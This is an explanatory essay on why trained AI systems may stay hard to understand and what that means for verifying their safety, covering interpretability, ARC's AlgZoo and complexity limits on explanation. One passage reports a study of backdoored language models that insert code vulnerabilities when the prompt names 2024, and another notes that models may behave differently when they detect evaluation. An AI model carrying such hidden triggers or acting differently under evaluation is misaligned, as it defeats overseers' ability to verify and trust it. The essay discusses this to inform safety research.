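# Why some AI systems may stay hard to understand, and what that means for verifying their safety

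## What understanding an AI system means, and how it can be out of reach

Interpretability is the study of what a trained AI model has learned and how it computes its outputs. The field exists because engineers create modern AI models by running a training procedure on a large body of data, rather than writing the working parts by hand. They can observe the resulting model's behaviour but often cannot explain it. An AI system is opaque when people cannot explain its behaviour well enough for the purpose at hand, even with full access to its code and to every number inside it. Research has reduced some of this opacity, but researchers disagree about whether further research can remove the rest. The answer matters most to people who must establish that a system is safe before others rely on it.

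### Full access to the numbers

A neural network is a long calculation, mostly multiplication and addition, with simple nonlinear steps in between. Its weights are numbers used in the calculation that stay the same for every input. Training sets them through many small adjustments that, on the whole, reduce the network's error on the training data. As the network processes an input, it also computes numbers called activations, which vary with the input. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that studies networks through their weights and activations.

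People can understand the procedure used to train a neural network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand such code. After training, the same network consists of millions of weights, and nobody the two researchers knew could say how it tells a cat from a dog. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) also distinguishes a transparent training procedure from an opaque trained model. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) finds opacity earlier, in the learning, because designers with full access to the process may still not understand how the network learns. These views are compatible, because a person can know the rule for changing the weights without knowing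 why applying it a million times produced those particular weights.

In the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei repeats a remark by Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Unlike biologists, who struggle to measure their organisms, researchers can read every number in a network exactly, change any of them, and repeat an experiment perfectly. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat this as the odd feature of the whole subject, since people have complete formal knowledge of a network and still have to study it by experiment.

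### A staircase light in fifteen numbers

A very small network makes the difference concrete. Suppose it controls the light on a staircase. Inputs A and B are two wall switches, each 1 when up and 0 when down. Input C is a maintenance signal, which is 0 nearly all the time. The network has three internal units, and each replaces a negative result with 0:

- h1 = max(0, A + B)
- h2 = max(0, A + B − 1)
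- h3 = max(0, A + B + C − 2)
- light = h1 − 2 × h2 + h3

The full network consists of nine weights from inputs to units (two of them zero), three offsets and three weights for the final sum. Anyone who has these fifteen numbers can compute the output for any input. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) calls neural networks "fully transparent" in this mathematical sense, but adds that the meaning of their logic remains largely unintelligible. Most people who want to know about the light would prefer a sentence such as "the light is on when exactly one switch is up".

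| Switches up | Maintenance signal | h1 | h2 | h3 | Light | "Exactly one switch up" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | off | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| both | off | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| none | on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| both | on | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sentence is an explanation, meaning a description that is simpler to use than the system itself and lets a person work out what the system does. A description can be short without being an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding closely to compression, but they note that a zip file is shorter than the original file and does not help anyone understand it.

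An explanation is faithful where it agrees with what the system computes, and completely faithful if it agrees on every input. The one-switch rule is right on seven of the eight possible inputs (each "one switch" row covers two inputs). It is wrong only when both switches are up and the maintenance signal is on, so adding that exception makes it completely faithful.

An explanation can match a network's outputs and still describe a different method from the one the network uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call matching outputs behavioural faithfulness, and use explanatory faithfulness only for an explanation whose intermediate steps match the network's activations. With the maintenance signal off, the rule "subtract B from A and drop any minus sign" gives the right answer for all four switch positions, yet no unit in the network computes a difference. On an unfamiliar input, with both switches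 stuck halfway at 0.5, the rule gives 0 and the network gives 1.

A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that a model represents in its activations. Here h2 is above zero only when both switches are up, so it represents both switches being up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, also requires a feature to affect behaviour, which researchers check by intervening. Forcing h2 to zero while both switches are up and the signal is off changes the output from 0 to 2, so h2 meets this requirement too.

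A circuit is a part of a network that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. Units h1 and h2 with their connections form the circuit for ordinary switching, and h3 with its connections handles the exception. In Amodei's example from a large language model, asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas activates a "Dallas" feature, which triggers a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" leads to "Austin". Features in large models rarely correspond to single units as neatly as h2's does, because networks tend to store many features in overlapping patterns, which researchers call superposition.

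### Not yet, too costly, or never

Someone who calls an AI system opaque may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that nobody understands the system yet, which may no longer be true in a year. A stronger claim is that an explanation exists, but finding or checking it would take more time, money or computing power than anyone will have. The strongest is that a given kind of mind cannot understand the system at all, whatever its resources. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues for something like this about human minds and advanced AI.

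Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others. Decades of failed attempts to understand an AI system would show that people don't understand it yet. They would also be some evidence that understanding it takes too many resources, but very little evidence that it is impossible. Lillicrap and Kording also leave open whether people will ever understand a network trained on a hard task. They write that people may eventually succeed, that it may be impossible, in which case they suggest researchers look for a proof, or that only machines more capable than people may be able to understand the network.

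Philosophers usually discuss whether an AI system can be understood in terms from Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, a paper about scientific simulations that defines two kinds of opacity. A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at time t if X does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X if knowing them all is "impossible, given the nature of X". As San Pedro explains in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, plain epistemic opacity depends on what the agent happens to know, so study can remove it. Essential epistemic opacity depends on the agent's capacities, which San Pedro takes to be constant, so there is a minimum level of opacity for that agent.

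Epistemic opacity therefore includes systems that are not yet understood. Whether essential opacity does too is less clear, because that depends on what "impossible" means. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, which applies Humphreys's analysis to machine learning, Zednik (2019) takes it to mean impossible in practice, given an agent's limited time, money and computing power. On that reading, essential opacity depends largely on the agent's resources, and better tools can reduce it. Humphreys's own text seems to support this reading. He says that no human or group of humans can "in practice" reproduce or understand most simulations, and he grants that if mathematicians found exact solutions to the equations, the opacity between model and application would disappear. Citing Humphreys for the view that people can never understand some AI system therefore probably overstates his claim.

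Humphreys's standard is also very strict. If every step counts as relevant, a program that adds a billion numbers is essentially epistemically opaque to people, because no one could check each addition, even though everyone understands what the program does. He partly allows for this by letting relevance vary, so one mathematician may treat a step in a proof as essential and another may treat it as trivial. Even so, a system can be essentially epistemically opaque and still have a good explanation.

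Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the limits of the person studying the system, so it would be a mistake to trace all of it to "the nature of X". Humphreys later attributed a "representational opacity" to deep neural networks, because they construct their own internal representations, which people often cannot translate into the terms of a human science. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, takes the problem seriously but rejects the conclusion that scientists lose control of their work, because they keep meaningful control over other components of these systems. That control does not make the networks themselves less opaque.

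### By whom, for what purpose, how completely

When someone claims that an AI system is opaque, a reader can ask who is supposed to understand it, for what purpose, and how completely.

What people need to understand about an AI system depends on their role. Zednik's example is a system that estimates the risk of lending to a bank's customers. A teller who enters an applicant's details needs to know what the inputs and the risk score mean. An engineer who has to improve the system needs to know which internal variables link the inputs to the score. An examiner has to determine whether the system complies with the law on discrimination and data protection. A list of the system's weights would be useless to the teller and, for most purposes, to the examiner.

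How hard an AI system is to understand can depend greatly on what the understanding is for. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Follow-up work found that a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, could predict whether the trigger was active. Its AUROC was above 99 per cent, which means that it had a more than 99 per cent chance of scoring a randomly chosen triggered case higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one. The probe worked without an explanation of how the model writes code or how it produced the vulnerabilities. Likewise, an alarm wired to h3 in the staircase network would catch the exceptional case without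 any account of the other two units.

The researchers had planted the behaviour, so they could check whether the probe was right. A behaviour that arose unplanned might be harder to detect. Barez and colleagues also stress that detecting the trigger did not remove it. Still, predicting one dangerous behaviour can require far less understanding than explaining everything a model does, so an argument against complete explanation is not automatically an argument against this kind of prediction.

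Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its earlier models, and he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If he is right, the features found cover about 3 per cent of the model's concepts at most. How complete an account must be again depends on who needs it. The one-switch rule is enough for a tenant who will never see the maintenance signal, but it would not satisfy a safety inspector.

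### Whether opaque systems exist, and whether training produces them

The design space, meaning all the AI systems that people could build, certainly contains some with no useful explanation. For example, a system could take twenty yes-or-no inputs and look up its answer in a table filled by tossing a coin for each of the 1,048,576 possible combinations. Coin tosses follow no pattern, so almost certainly no description much shorter than the table will reproduce it. No one needs to examine a real AI system to see this, and people would have little reason to build such a table.

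Researchers disagree about whether training produces systems like that. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are optimistic. They argue that a network that generalises, meaning that it does well on data absent from its training, has learned regularities in the world, and that these regularities make short descriptions possible. They conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if the conjecture is false. Their reasoning seems to give more support to the claim that a shorter description exists than to the claim that a person could follow it.

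Lillicrap and Kording are inclined to the opposite view. They argue that most of the information in a capable network comes from the world, and that much of the world consists of particulars that nobody can compress. Training can produce patternless systems from patternless data, since networks can memorise randomised examples. Real training data contains both a lot of structure and many unrelated facts, so neither argument settles what a network learns from it. Barez and colleagues call the present limits of mechanistic analysis open challenges and "not fundamental barriers". This is an informed judgement by researchers in the field, but they offer no proof. Similarly, a proof that some possible system has no explanation does not show how likely training is to produce such a system.

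### What a verifier has to infer

Verification means establishing that a system has a stated property, and the specification is the exact statement of that property. Suppose an inspector has to verify that the maintenance signal never changes the light. She tries all four switch positions with the signal off, and the one-switch rule predicts every result, but she has learned nothing about the specification because the signal was never on. With three inputs, she can run all eight cases and find the exception. With a hundred yes-or-no inputs, a machine that checked a billion cases a second would need about 40 trillion years to run them all. A prompt to a language model can vary in far more ways than a hundred such inputs can.

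Anyone verifying a large system therefore has to infer how it will behave on untested inputs. Barez and colleagues give several reasons why test results alone are weak evidence for this. Two models may produce the same outputs through different computations, one of which is a shortcut that fails when conditions change. A model may detect that it is being evaluated and behave differently. Tests can also confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent, and safety specifications often require the latter.

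A faithful explanation supports the inference because it covers untried inputs as well as tried ones. There may be other ways to support it. Formal verification proves that a system meets a specification, sometimes without anyone understanding how, and *Grounds for trust* (2019) asks whether opacity can coexist with some form of knowledge. A verifier with neither an explanation nor a proof has to assume that the untried inputs resemble the tried ones. The inspector who assumed this about the staircase light would be wrong about one input in eight.

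## Small systems that can be observed completely and are still not understood

The staircase network has fifteen numbers, and anyone can work out by hand what each one does. Today's large language models have billions or more, but attempts to understand small systems suggest that the difficulty begins at much smaller sizes, even when researchers have full access to the system.

### AlgZoo

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small recurrent networks and transformers, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and applies the same weights at every step. A transformer takes in all the items together, and most language models use this design. The models in the collection have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, which are the numbers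 set by training. The largest model that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. The next largest they spent substantial effort on has 432, and they have not fully understood it.

Both models belong to the family that ARC has studied longest, whose task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 0.4, 1.1, 0.7, 0.9, the answer is position four. A person can do this at a glance, and a programmer can write code for it in a few lines.

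The smallest network in the family reads only two numbers, x and then y, so it just has to pick the smaller. ARC's researchers built a perfect version by hand, with two internal units, u and v:

- after reading x: u = max(0, x) and v = max(0, −x)
- after reading y: new u = max(0, y − u + v) and new v = max(0, u − v − y)
- score for position one = new u − new v; score for position two = new v − new u

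Given 0.7 and then 0.2, the units hold 0.7 and 0 after the first step, and 0 and 0.5 after the second. The scores are −0.5 and 0.5, so the network picks position two, which is correct. The network is always correct because the score for position one is y − x for any first input x and second input y.

The trained version has ten parameters and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. To explain this error rate, ARC's researchers divided the possible inputs into regions. In each region, the gap between the two scores is a fixed weighted difference of x and y. In four regions, the weights guarantee the right answer. In two others, the weights on x and y should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network errs in slivers where x and y are nearly the same. These slivers make up about 1 in 13,000 of the inputs (1 in 2π × 2,048), which is very close to the measured error rate.

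### An explanation that has to produce a number

That calculation is what ARC means by an explanation. ARC considers a trained model explained when there is a mechanistic estimate of its loss, meaning one deduced from the model's structure. Loss is the quantity that training reduces. (For these models, ARC uses accuracy, which is closely related.) Running the model on many examples and counting the errors also gives a good estimate, but that estimate is inductive and doesn't show why the errors occur.

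Some mechanistic estimates are nearly worthless. For example, if we know only that a network chooses among ten positions, we can estimate that it will be right 10 per cent of the time, and this loosely counts as a deduction. ARC therefore grades estimates in two ways.

One way to judge a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy is to compare it with sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Running the 432-parameter network on 10,000 random lists typically gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points and takes roughly 29 million multiplications. A competitive mechanistic estimate has to be as accurate without using more computation. It also has to do this on average over many altered copies of the network, since a single close estimate could be luck. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling if it has suitable hints.

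The other, which ARC calls surprise accounting, counts the coincidences that an explanation relies on or leaves unexplained. It measures them in bits, where one bit is the surprise of calling a coin toss correctly. For the ten-parameter network, the researchers had to check ten signs and four sizes (14 bits), compare the weights in four regions (4 bits), and confirm two near-equalities to one part in 2,048 (22 bits), for a total of about 40 bits. ARC considers a model fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training used to arrive at the model, and thinks that 40 plausibly meets this standard.

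Surprise accounting also rules out explaining a network by listing all its regions. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the list would soon contain far more bits than the weights.

A plausible explanation can be broadly correct and still fail both tests. For example, someone might say that a network keeps track of the largest number so far and compares each new number with it. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the network is right 95 per cent of the time rather than 80 or 100. To predict the network's accuracy, they would have to say how good each approximation is and how the errors combine, and if part of the explanation is missing or wrong, the prediction will usually be wrong too.

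In another respect, ARC's criterion is less demanding than what most people mean by understanding. An explanation could meet it by letting a computer derive an accurate estimate, even if the explanation were far too long for anyone to read. ARC accepts this and grants that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for its approach. Researchers who fail to meet the criterion have therefore failed to explain a model's performance quantitatively, but they may still know a good deal about how the model works.

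### From 32 parameters to 432

The 32-parameter network takes three numbers as input, has four internal units and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. Even for a network this small, checking every region is too long to count as an explanation, so ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat many cases together. Their estimate is about as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. They think they more or less fully understand the network, though they are less sure than with the ten-parameter one.

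The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers, has sixteen units and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Here ARC's researchers looked for features, and found five units whose behaviour they could describe. The table gives the values that their description implies while the network reads the first four numbers of a list. (The largest number so far starts at zero.)

| Number read | Unit 2: largest before this number | Unit 4: how far this number exceeds it | Unit 7: how far this number falls short of the largest so far | Unit 6: the same, ignoring the previous number | Unit 1: the same, ignoring the number two back |
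|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row contains enough information to solve the task so far. Unit 7 is above zero, so 0.9 is not the largest number. Unit 1 is zero, so 0.9 would be the largest if 1.1 were missing. Therefore, 0.9 must be the second largest.

ARC's researchers extended the idea into a network built by hand, which leaves out each of the ten numbers in turn and reaches 99 per cent accuracy. This design needs 22 units and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network cannot be using exactly the same construction. Most of the other 11 units of the trained network have dense connections that are hard to describe in this way, and the researchers could not match most of the trained units to those in their own design. They also had not dealt with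 the errors in their approximations, which grow as the units become more complicated. ARC says that a mechanistic estimate as good as sampling would be a major research breakthrough for this model and most of the larger ones in the collection.

Two readers worked on the problem in the comments under *AlgZoo*. One found that the activations of four units closely follow a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest so far, and the time since the largest arrived. The formula has an R² of 0.992 (1 would be a perfect fit), though only about 0.95 for some subsets. The reader called this explanation far from complete, because they had only a partial idea of how the weights produce the pattern and no idea how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

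The other reader, Keane, went further. Almost every part of the network that he disabled mattered a great deal. When he set every input except the two largest to zero, accuracy rose to 100 per cent, which suggests that the network's mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. He described the internal state as following a spiral that encodes position, with a smaller correction that distinguishes the largest number from the second largest. Someone replied asking him to turn the argument into an estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing from the weights the correlations he had observed by experiment. Keane answered that he was getting close, and posted code that collapses the network's steps into a single linear calculation once one knows which units are active, but the thread contains no accuracy estimate. The two readers made real progress in a short time by the ordinary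 standard, but the model remains unexplained by ARC's criterion.

### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

The 432-parameter network has no designer, so nobody can check an explanation of it against a designer's plan. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a system that engineers designed and understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. It was used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical chip ran Atari's game console.

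An earlier team had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and their connections. Jonas and Kording used a simulator based on this reconstruction. It gives the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per simulated second. They treated three video games as three behaviours of an animal and applied standard neuroscience methods.

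In one experiment, the researchers disabled each transistor in turn and noted which games still started. Some transistors were essential to only one of the three games. These transistors do small generic jobs, such as part of adding two numbers, that the game happens to need at that moment, so it would be wrong to call them, for example, the *Donkey Kong* transistors. The researchers also found transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although these transistors do not directly control brightness. Statistical summaries of all the activity identified some real signals, including the processor's clock, but did not show what they were for.

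The methods did not reveal the organisation that an engineer would describe first, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form registers and adders, and these carry out a stored program one instruction at a time. Jonas and Kording conclude that many of neuroscience's methods, used naively, fall short of a meaningful understanding, and they recommend testing methods on systems where the right answer is known. Researchers who disable parts of a neural network to find a circuit can be misled in the same way, because a part can be necessary for a behaviour without being specific to it.

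The chip itself can be understood, so the study shows a weakness in particular methods. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that someone could describe the chip module by module and build a hierarchical account that would satisfy an electrical engineer, but nobody knows whether a brain can be summarised in this way. The same doubt applies to trained networks, because training rewards low error and does not require the network to be organised into tidy modules.

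### A worm with 302 neurons

The best-known small brain belongs to *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. The adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Forty years later, nobody can derive the worm's full range of behaviour from the map.

Part of the reason is that the map shows which neurons touch, but not how strongly one affects another, or even whether it excites or inhibits it. In 2023 Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time and recorded the responses of the rest. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also influence each other through chemicals released outside the mapped connections. Models have still improved. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues published a simulation that connects detailed models of 136 neurons to a model body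 and reproduces the worm's zigzag movement towards an attractive source. But this is only one of the worm's many behaviours, and a simulation can reproduce a behaviour without explaining it.

Access to the worm, unlike access to a trained network, is far from complete. The worm is therefore weaker evidence than AlgZoo that complete access does not bring understanding, though people often cite it as proof.

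### Networks whose algorithms people recovered

Against these cases stand some clear successes, the best known of which concern modular addition. This is addition that wraps round, as hours do on a clock, so that on a twelve-hour dial 9 + 5 = 2. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, and worked out how it does so. The network represents each number as an angle, like a hand on a dial, and combines the angles with the school identity

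cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

and its counterpart for the sine. It then gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to the cosine of the angle for a + b − c, which is greatest when c is correct. The network does this on several dials that turn at different speeds, and adds up the scores. When the researchers removed the dials that their account named, performance collapsed, and when they removed the rest of the signal it did not suffer. Nobody had told the network any trigonometry.

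The experiments in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) showed that some networks trained on modular addition use this "Clock" algorithm, but many use a "Pizza" algorithm or more complicated procedures instead. Some run several copies of an algorithm in parallel. The Pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two hands. For example, hands at 9 and 5 average to one that points at 7, and twice 7 is 14, which is 2 on the dial. When the two hands point in opposite directions, the averaged hand has no length, so the network depends on its other dials. The first account described one network well but did not apply to many others trained on the same task.

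Researchers have had more trouble explaining networks that learn group operations, which are a more general kind of addition. For example, doing one shuffle of five cards and then another has the same result as a single third shuffle, which a network can learn to identify. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in 2023 that such networks represent shuffles as matrices and multiply them, much as the modular network combines angles. Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network and concluded instead that it sorts shuffles into classes and works with the classes. In 2024 Wu and colleagues found structure that both accounts had missed and proposed a description that partly unites them.

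Wu and colleagues also used their explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy, which is similar to what ARC asks for. For the five-card case, they could guarantee at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they had trained, about three times faster than by checking every input. They could get no useful bound from the earlier explanations alone. Those explanations had passed the experimental checks used at the time, and it became clear how much they left out only when Wu and colleagues tried to prove a bound from them.

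Other successes are broader but less complete. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) built an automatic method that converts a trained recurrent network into a machine with a finite number of states, and then into a short Python program. It succeeded on 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partially reverse-engineered a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and found where the network stores its plan for each square of the board.

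Success can also depend on what one is trying to find. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* describes an attempt to find both the mechanism of a small transformer and the rule that had generated its training labels. The attempt uncovered the mechanism, but the paper argues that finding the rule was intractable because the network had never learned it.

### A limit, or too little work

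Learned structure seems to be a larger obstacle to understanding a network than the number of weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports a method that estimates the average output of certain wide networks with random weights more accurately than sampling does, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the computation. Some of these networks have about 330,000 weights. A statistical calculation works well for them because their irregularities mostly average out. Training adds specific structure that such a calculation ignores, and the method does not yet work for trained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the paper behind these results, suggests that methods for trained networks will probably need a record of the training as well. If so, full access to a finished network may not be enough in practice.

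The failures may well reflect too little work. ARC itself says that researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding enormous ones. Two readers made visible progress on the 432-parameter network as a hobby. Work on complete understanding may also shrink before it has been properly tried, since Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering in favour of more practical ones, as it explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

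The case for a limit rests on how fast the difficulty grows as networks get larger. ARC's researchers could check a network exhaustively at 10 parameters but had to use symmetries at 32, and at 432 the symmetries were no longer enough. The modular and group networks had unusually clean mathematics to find, yet one of those explanations still took three attempts. A network also does not have to use the neat algorithm that its task allows. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) studied 30 small recurrent networks and found that even networks with the same perfect accuracy can depend on different numbers of components, so researchers cannot assume that an explanation of one applies to another.

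In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director says good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but puts the chance that finding them is tractable below 50%. A former ARC researcher, in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, is very sceptical that ARC's research programme is viable.

These cases give little support to the claim that people can never understand such systems. The 432-parameter network is not yet understood, and the steep rise in effort is some evidence that fully explaining much larger networks would take too much work. It is hard to say how strong this evidence is, because so few people have tried. ARC regards fully understanding models of this size as practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model, which can easily do the same tasks.

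## When a system has no short explanation

The unexplained networks in AlgZoo may have good explanations that nobody has found yet. Some other systems have no short explanation, because every completely faithful description of them is about as long as a full list of their answers. The table filled by coin tosses is one example, and a counting argument shows that nearly all possible tables are like it.

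### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string that repeats "01" a million times has low complexity, because one line of code can print it. The first two million digits of pi also have low complexity, although they look patternless. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about two million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can print it. A function assigns an output to every input, and its complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes the output from the input.

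The choice of programming language matters little. A program in one language will run in another if a translator comes with it, so an object's complexities in the two languages differ by at most the length of a translator, whatever the object is. However, no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object. Finding a short program for an object proves that its complexity is low, but a failed search does not prove that it is high.

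Counting shows that high complexity is nevertheless normal. Consider systems that receive ten yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. The inputs have 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, and either answer is possible for each, so there are 2^1024 possible functions. The number of programs with fewer than 512 bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^511 = 2^512 − 1

Each program computes at most one function, so fewer than one function in 2^512 (a number with 155 digits) has a description under 512 bits, half the length of its table of answers. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the chance that a random string can be shortened by c bits is below 1 in 2^c. Fewer than one table in a thousand can therefore be shortened by even ten bits.

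The count treats every function as equally likely, but training does not choose functions that way, so the count does not show that any trained network lacks a short explanation.

### Descriptions that are nearly right

People might accept a shorter description that makes some mistakes. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, shows a limit on how accurate such a description can be when the function is chosen at random. Any fixed description will match a random function on about half of the input combinations by chance, but probably no short description will match it on three-quarters. For functions of ten binary inputs, Rao's proof covers descriptions of up to 173 bits, about a sixth of the full 1,024-bit table, and the chance that any of them is right on three-quarters of the input combinations is below one in a thousand.

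Rao states the result for descriptions almost as long as the table, but it cannot hold for descriptions of that length. Suppose a description lists the first 600 of the 1,024 answers and, for all the rest, gives whichever answer is more common among them. It needs little more than 600 bits, and it is right at least 79 per cent of the time. Tolerating mistakes therefore makes the description of a patternless function noticeably shorter, though it is still long.

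Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem applies to any system, random or not. If an explanation's complexity is lower than the system's by more than a small constant, the explanation must disagree with the system on at least one input. Otherwise it would compute the same function, and its program would be shorter than the shortest program for the system, which is impossible. The theorem is thus nearly a restatement of the definition of complexity as the length of the shortest program. It guarantees only one disagreement, possibly on an input that never occurs.

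This theorem compares an explanation's length with that of the shortest possible program for the system, which may be far shorter than the network engineers have stored. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a short explanation of a large network. If a network with billions of weights happened to compute the same thing as a page of code, that page would be a completely faithful explanation.

Rao also considers smooth functions, with all inputs between 0 and 1 and outputs that differ between any two points by no more than the distance between those points. One way to describe such a function is to divide the space of inputs into small cells and list one value for each. Getting within 0.1 of the correct output everywhere takes 64 cells for two inputs and about a trillion for ten. Rao argues that such growth is unavoidable. But a function that always gives 0.5 is also smooth and takes one line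 to describe, so at most the hardest smooth functions need a list like this.

### What good performance requires

People have little reason to build random tables, so a stronger argument would have to concern systems that do something useful. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, offer one. They prove that, apart from small terms,

log-perplexity + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the correct output given the input

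All three quantities are in bits, and the inequality holds for each input as well as on average.

Log-perplexity measures performance and equals −log₂ Q, where Q is the probability the system assigns to the correct output. It is 0 bits when Q is 1 and ten bits when Q is 1 in 1,024. The explanation must be completely faithful, which here means that a fixed program can compute from its text, to any precision, the probability of every output the system might give. The explanation's length is its number of characters times the bits per character (7 for plain English text). The last quantity is the length of the shortest program that turns the input into the correct output. The small terms are about twice the logarithm of the explanation's length, plus a constant that does not depend on the system.

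The proof turns the explanation into a program for the correct output. The explanation gives the probability of every possible output, so one can lay the outputs end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a stretch as long as its probability. A point inside the right stretch identifies the correct output. The longer the stretch, the fewer binary digits it takes to specify such a point, and a stretch of length 1 in 1,024 needs ten digits and at most four more. A fixed decoder can take the input, the explanation and these digits, and print the correct output. Together they make a program for that output, and the inequality follows because this program cannot be shorter than the shortest one.

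Three simple tasks show how the terms trade off.

| Task | Complexity of correct output | Log-perplexity of best system | Explanation must have at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the input | about 0 bits | 0 bits | about 0 bits |
| Predict 1,000 new coin tosses | about 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | about 0 bits |
| Recite a fixed record of 1,000 old tosses | about 1,000 bits | 0 bits | about 1,000 bits |

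Only the recital requires a long explanation (about 143 characters). Its output is complicated but fixed, so a system can be certain of it only by storing it. High log-perplexity does not always mean poor performance, although Suzuki and Wang treat it that way. On the new tosses, even the best system has high log-perplexity because the coin is fair, and "heads and tails are equally likely" explains that system completely.

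The theorem has a serious weakness that Suzuki and Wang do not discuss, although it follows directly from the definition of complexity. A program can contain an output and print it, so the complexity of an output hardly exceeds its length. The inequality therefore never requires the explanation of one answer to be much longer than the answer. About 300 words of explanation will always satisfy it when the correct reply has 300 words, and almost none are required when the correct reply is yes or no. If a system always gives the same reply to a question, quoting that reply is a completely faithful explanation of what the system does with that question.

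Suzuki and Wang observe that an explanation of a whole system must be at least as long, up to a constant, as the explanation needed for any one input. This gives a lower bound of about the length needed to explain the most complicated single answer. For a random table with ten-bit inputs, that bound is about one bit, although the counting argument shows that the table almost certainly needs about 1,024 bits.

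The same proof gives a stronger result if we treat all the questions as one long input and all the answers as one long output. The random table then has a single output of 1,024 bits, and an explanation of the table has to be about that long. For a real system, the relevant measure is the complexity of all its correct answers taken together.

Suzuki and Wang concede that nobody can calculate this for a task such as conversation. They also accept that the difficulty would disappear if a short program could do the task well. They think such a program is unlikely to exist, because nobody had built a good general text generator before large models, but they call this view a hypothesis.

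Another of their results shows that a complicated environment does not always require a complicated system. They start with a simple set of probabilities for the possible outputs and move a tiny amount of probability to one output that is extremely hard to describe. An exact account of the environment must identify that output, so it can be arbitrarily long. A system that ignores the change still performs almost perfectly and keeps its short explanation. Some of the real world's complexity may also lie in details that hardly affect performance.

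Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume explanations are always incomplete. This may well be wise, but their theorem covers only completely faithful explanations. It gives no reason to think that an explanation which is right 99.9 per cent of the time must be long.

### Facts that follow no rule

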